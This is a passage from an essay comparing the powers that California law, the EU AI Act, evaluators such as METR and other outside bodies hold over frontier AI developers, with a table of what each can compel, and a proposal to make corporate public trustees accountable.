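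The California law mostly requires a company to keep promises that the company wrote itself. It doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, and the state can't use it to keep a company from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $600 million that an early release earned in the example. The law also covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company that finds more efficient methods may be able to build a very capable model with fewer.

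The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing the authority that Berle's argument depended on. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on such a model, order the developer to make changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could owe $1.2 billion, twice the gain from the early release.

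| Outside body | What it can compel | What it can only publish or request |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nothing | Its findings, after narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Nothing | Their findings within an agreed scope, after redactions and possible delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Nothing by law | Whatever the companies and the coming standards allow |
| State of California | A published framework that the company must follow, and incident reports; fines through a court | Yearly summaries of incidents, without company names |
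| European Commission | Documents, access for testing, safety changes and withdrawal from the European market; fines | Its views on models that a company never offers in Europe |

The Commission's power is limited because a developer could keep a model out of Europe and release it everywhere else. But the developer would lose a very large market, so the Commission's threat still matters. It matters less to a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

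All of these bodies deal with the companies, not with the people who are supposed to control them for the public. None can remove an Anthropic trustee, make the Trust fill an empty seat or require OpenAI's safety committee to explain why it allowed a model's release. A legislature could change that fairly easily by requiring any developer that advertises a public trustee to publish the trustee's full powers, how others can override them and a yearly account of how the trustee used them.
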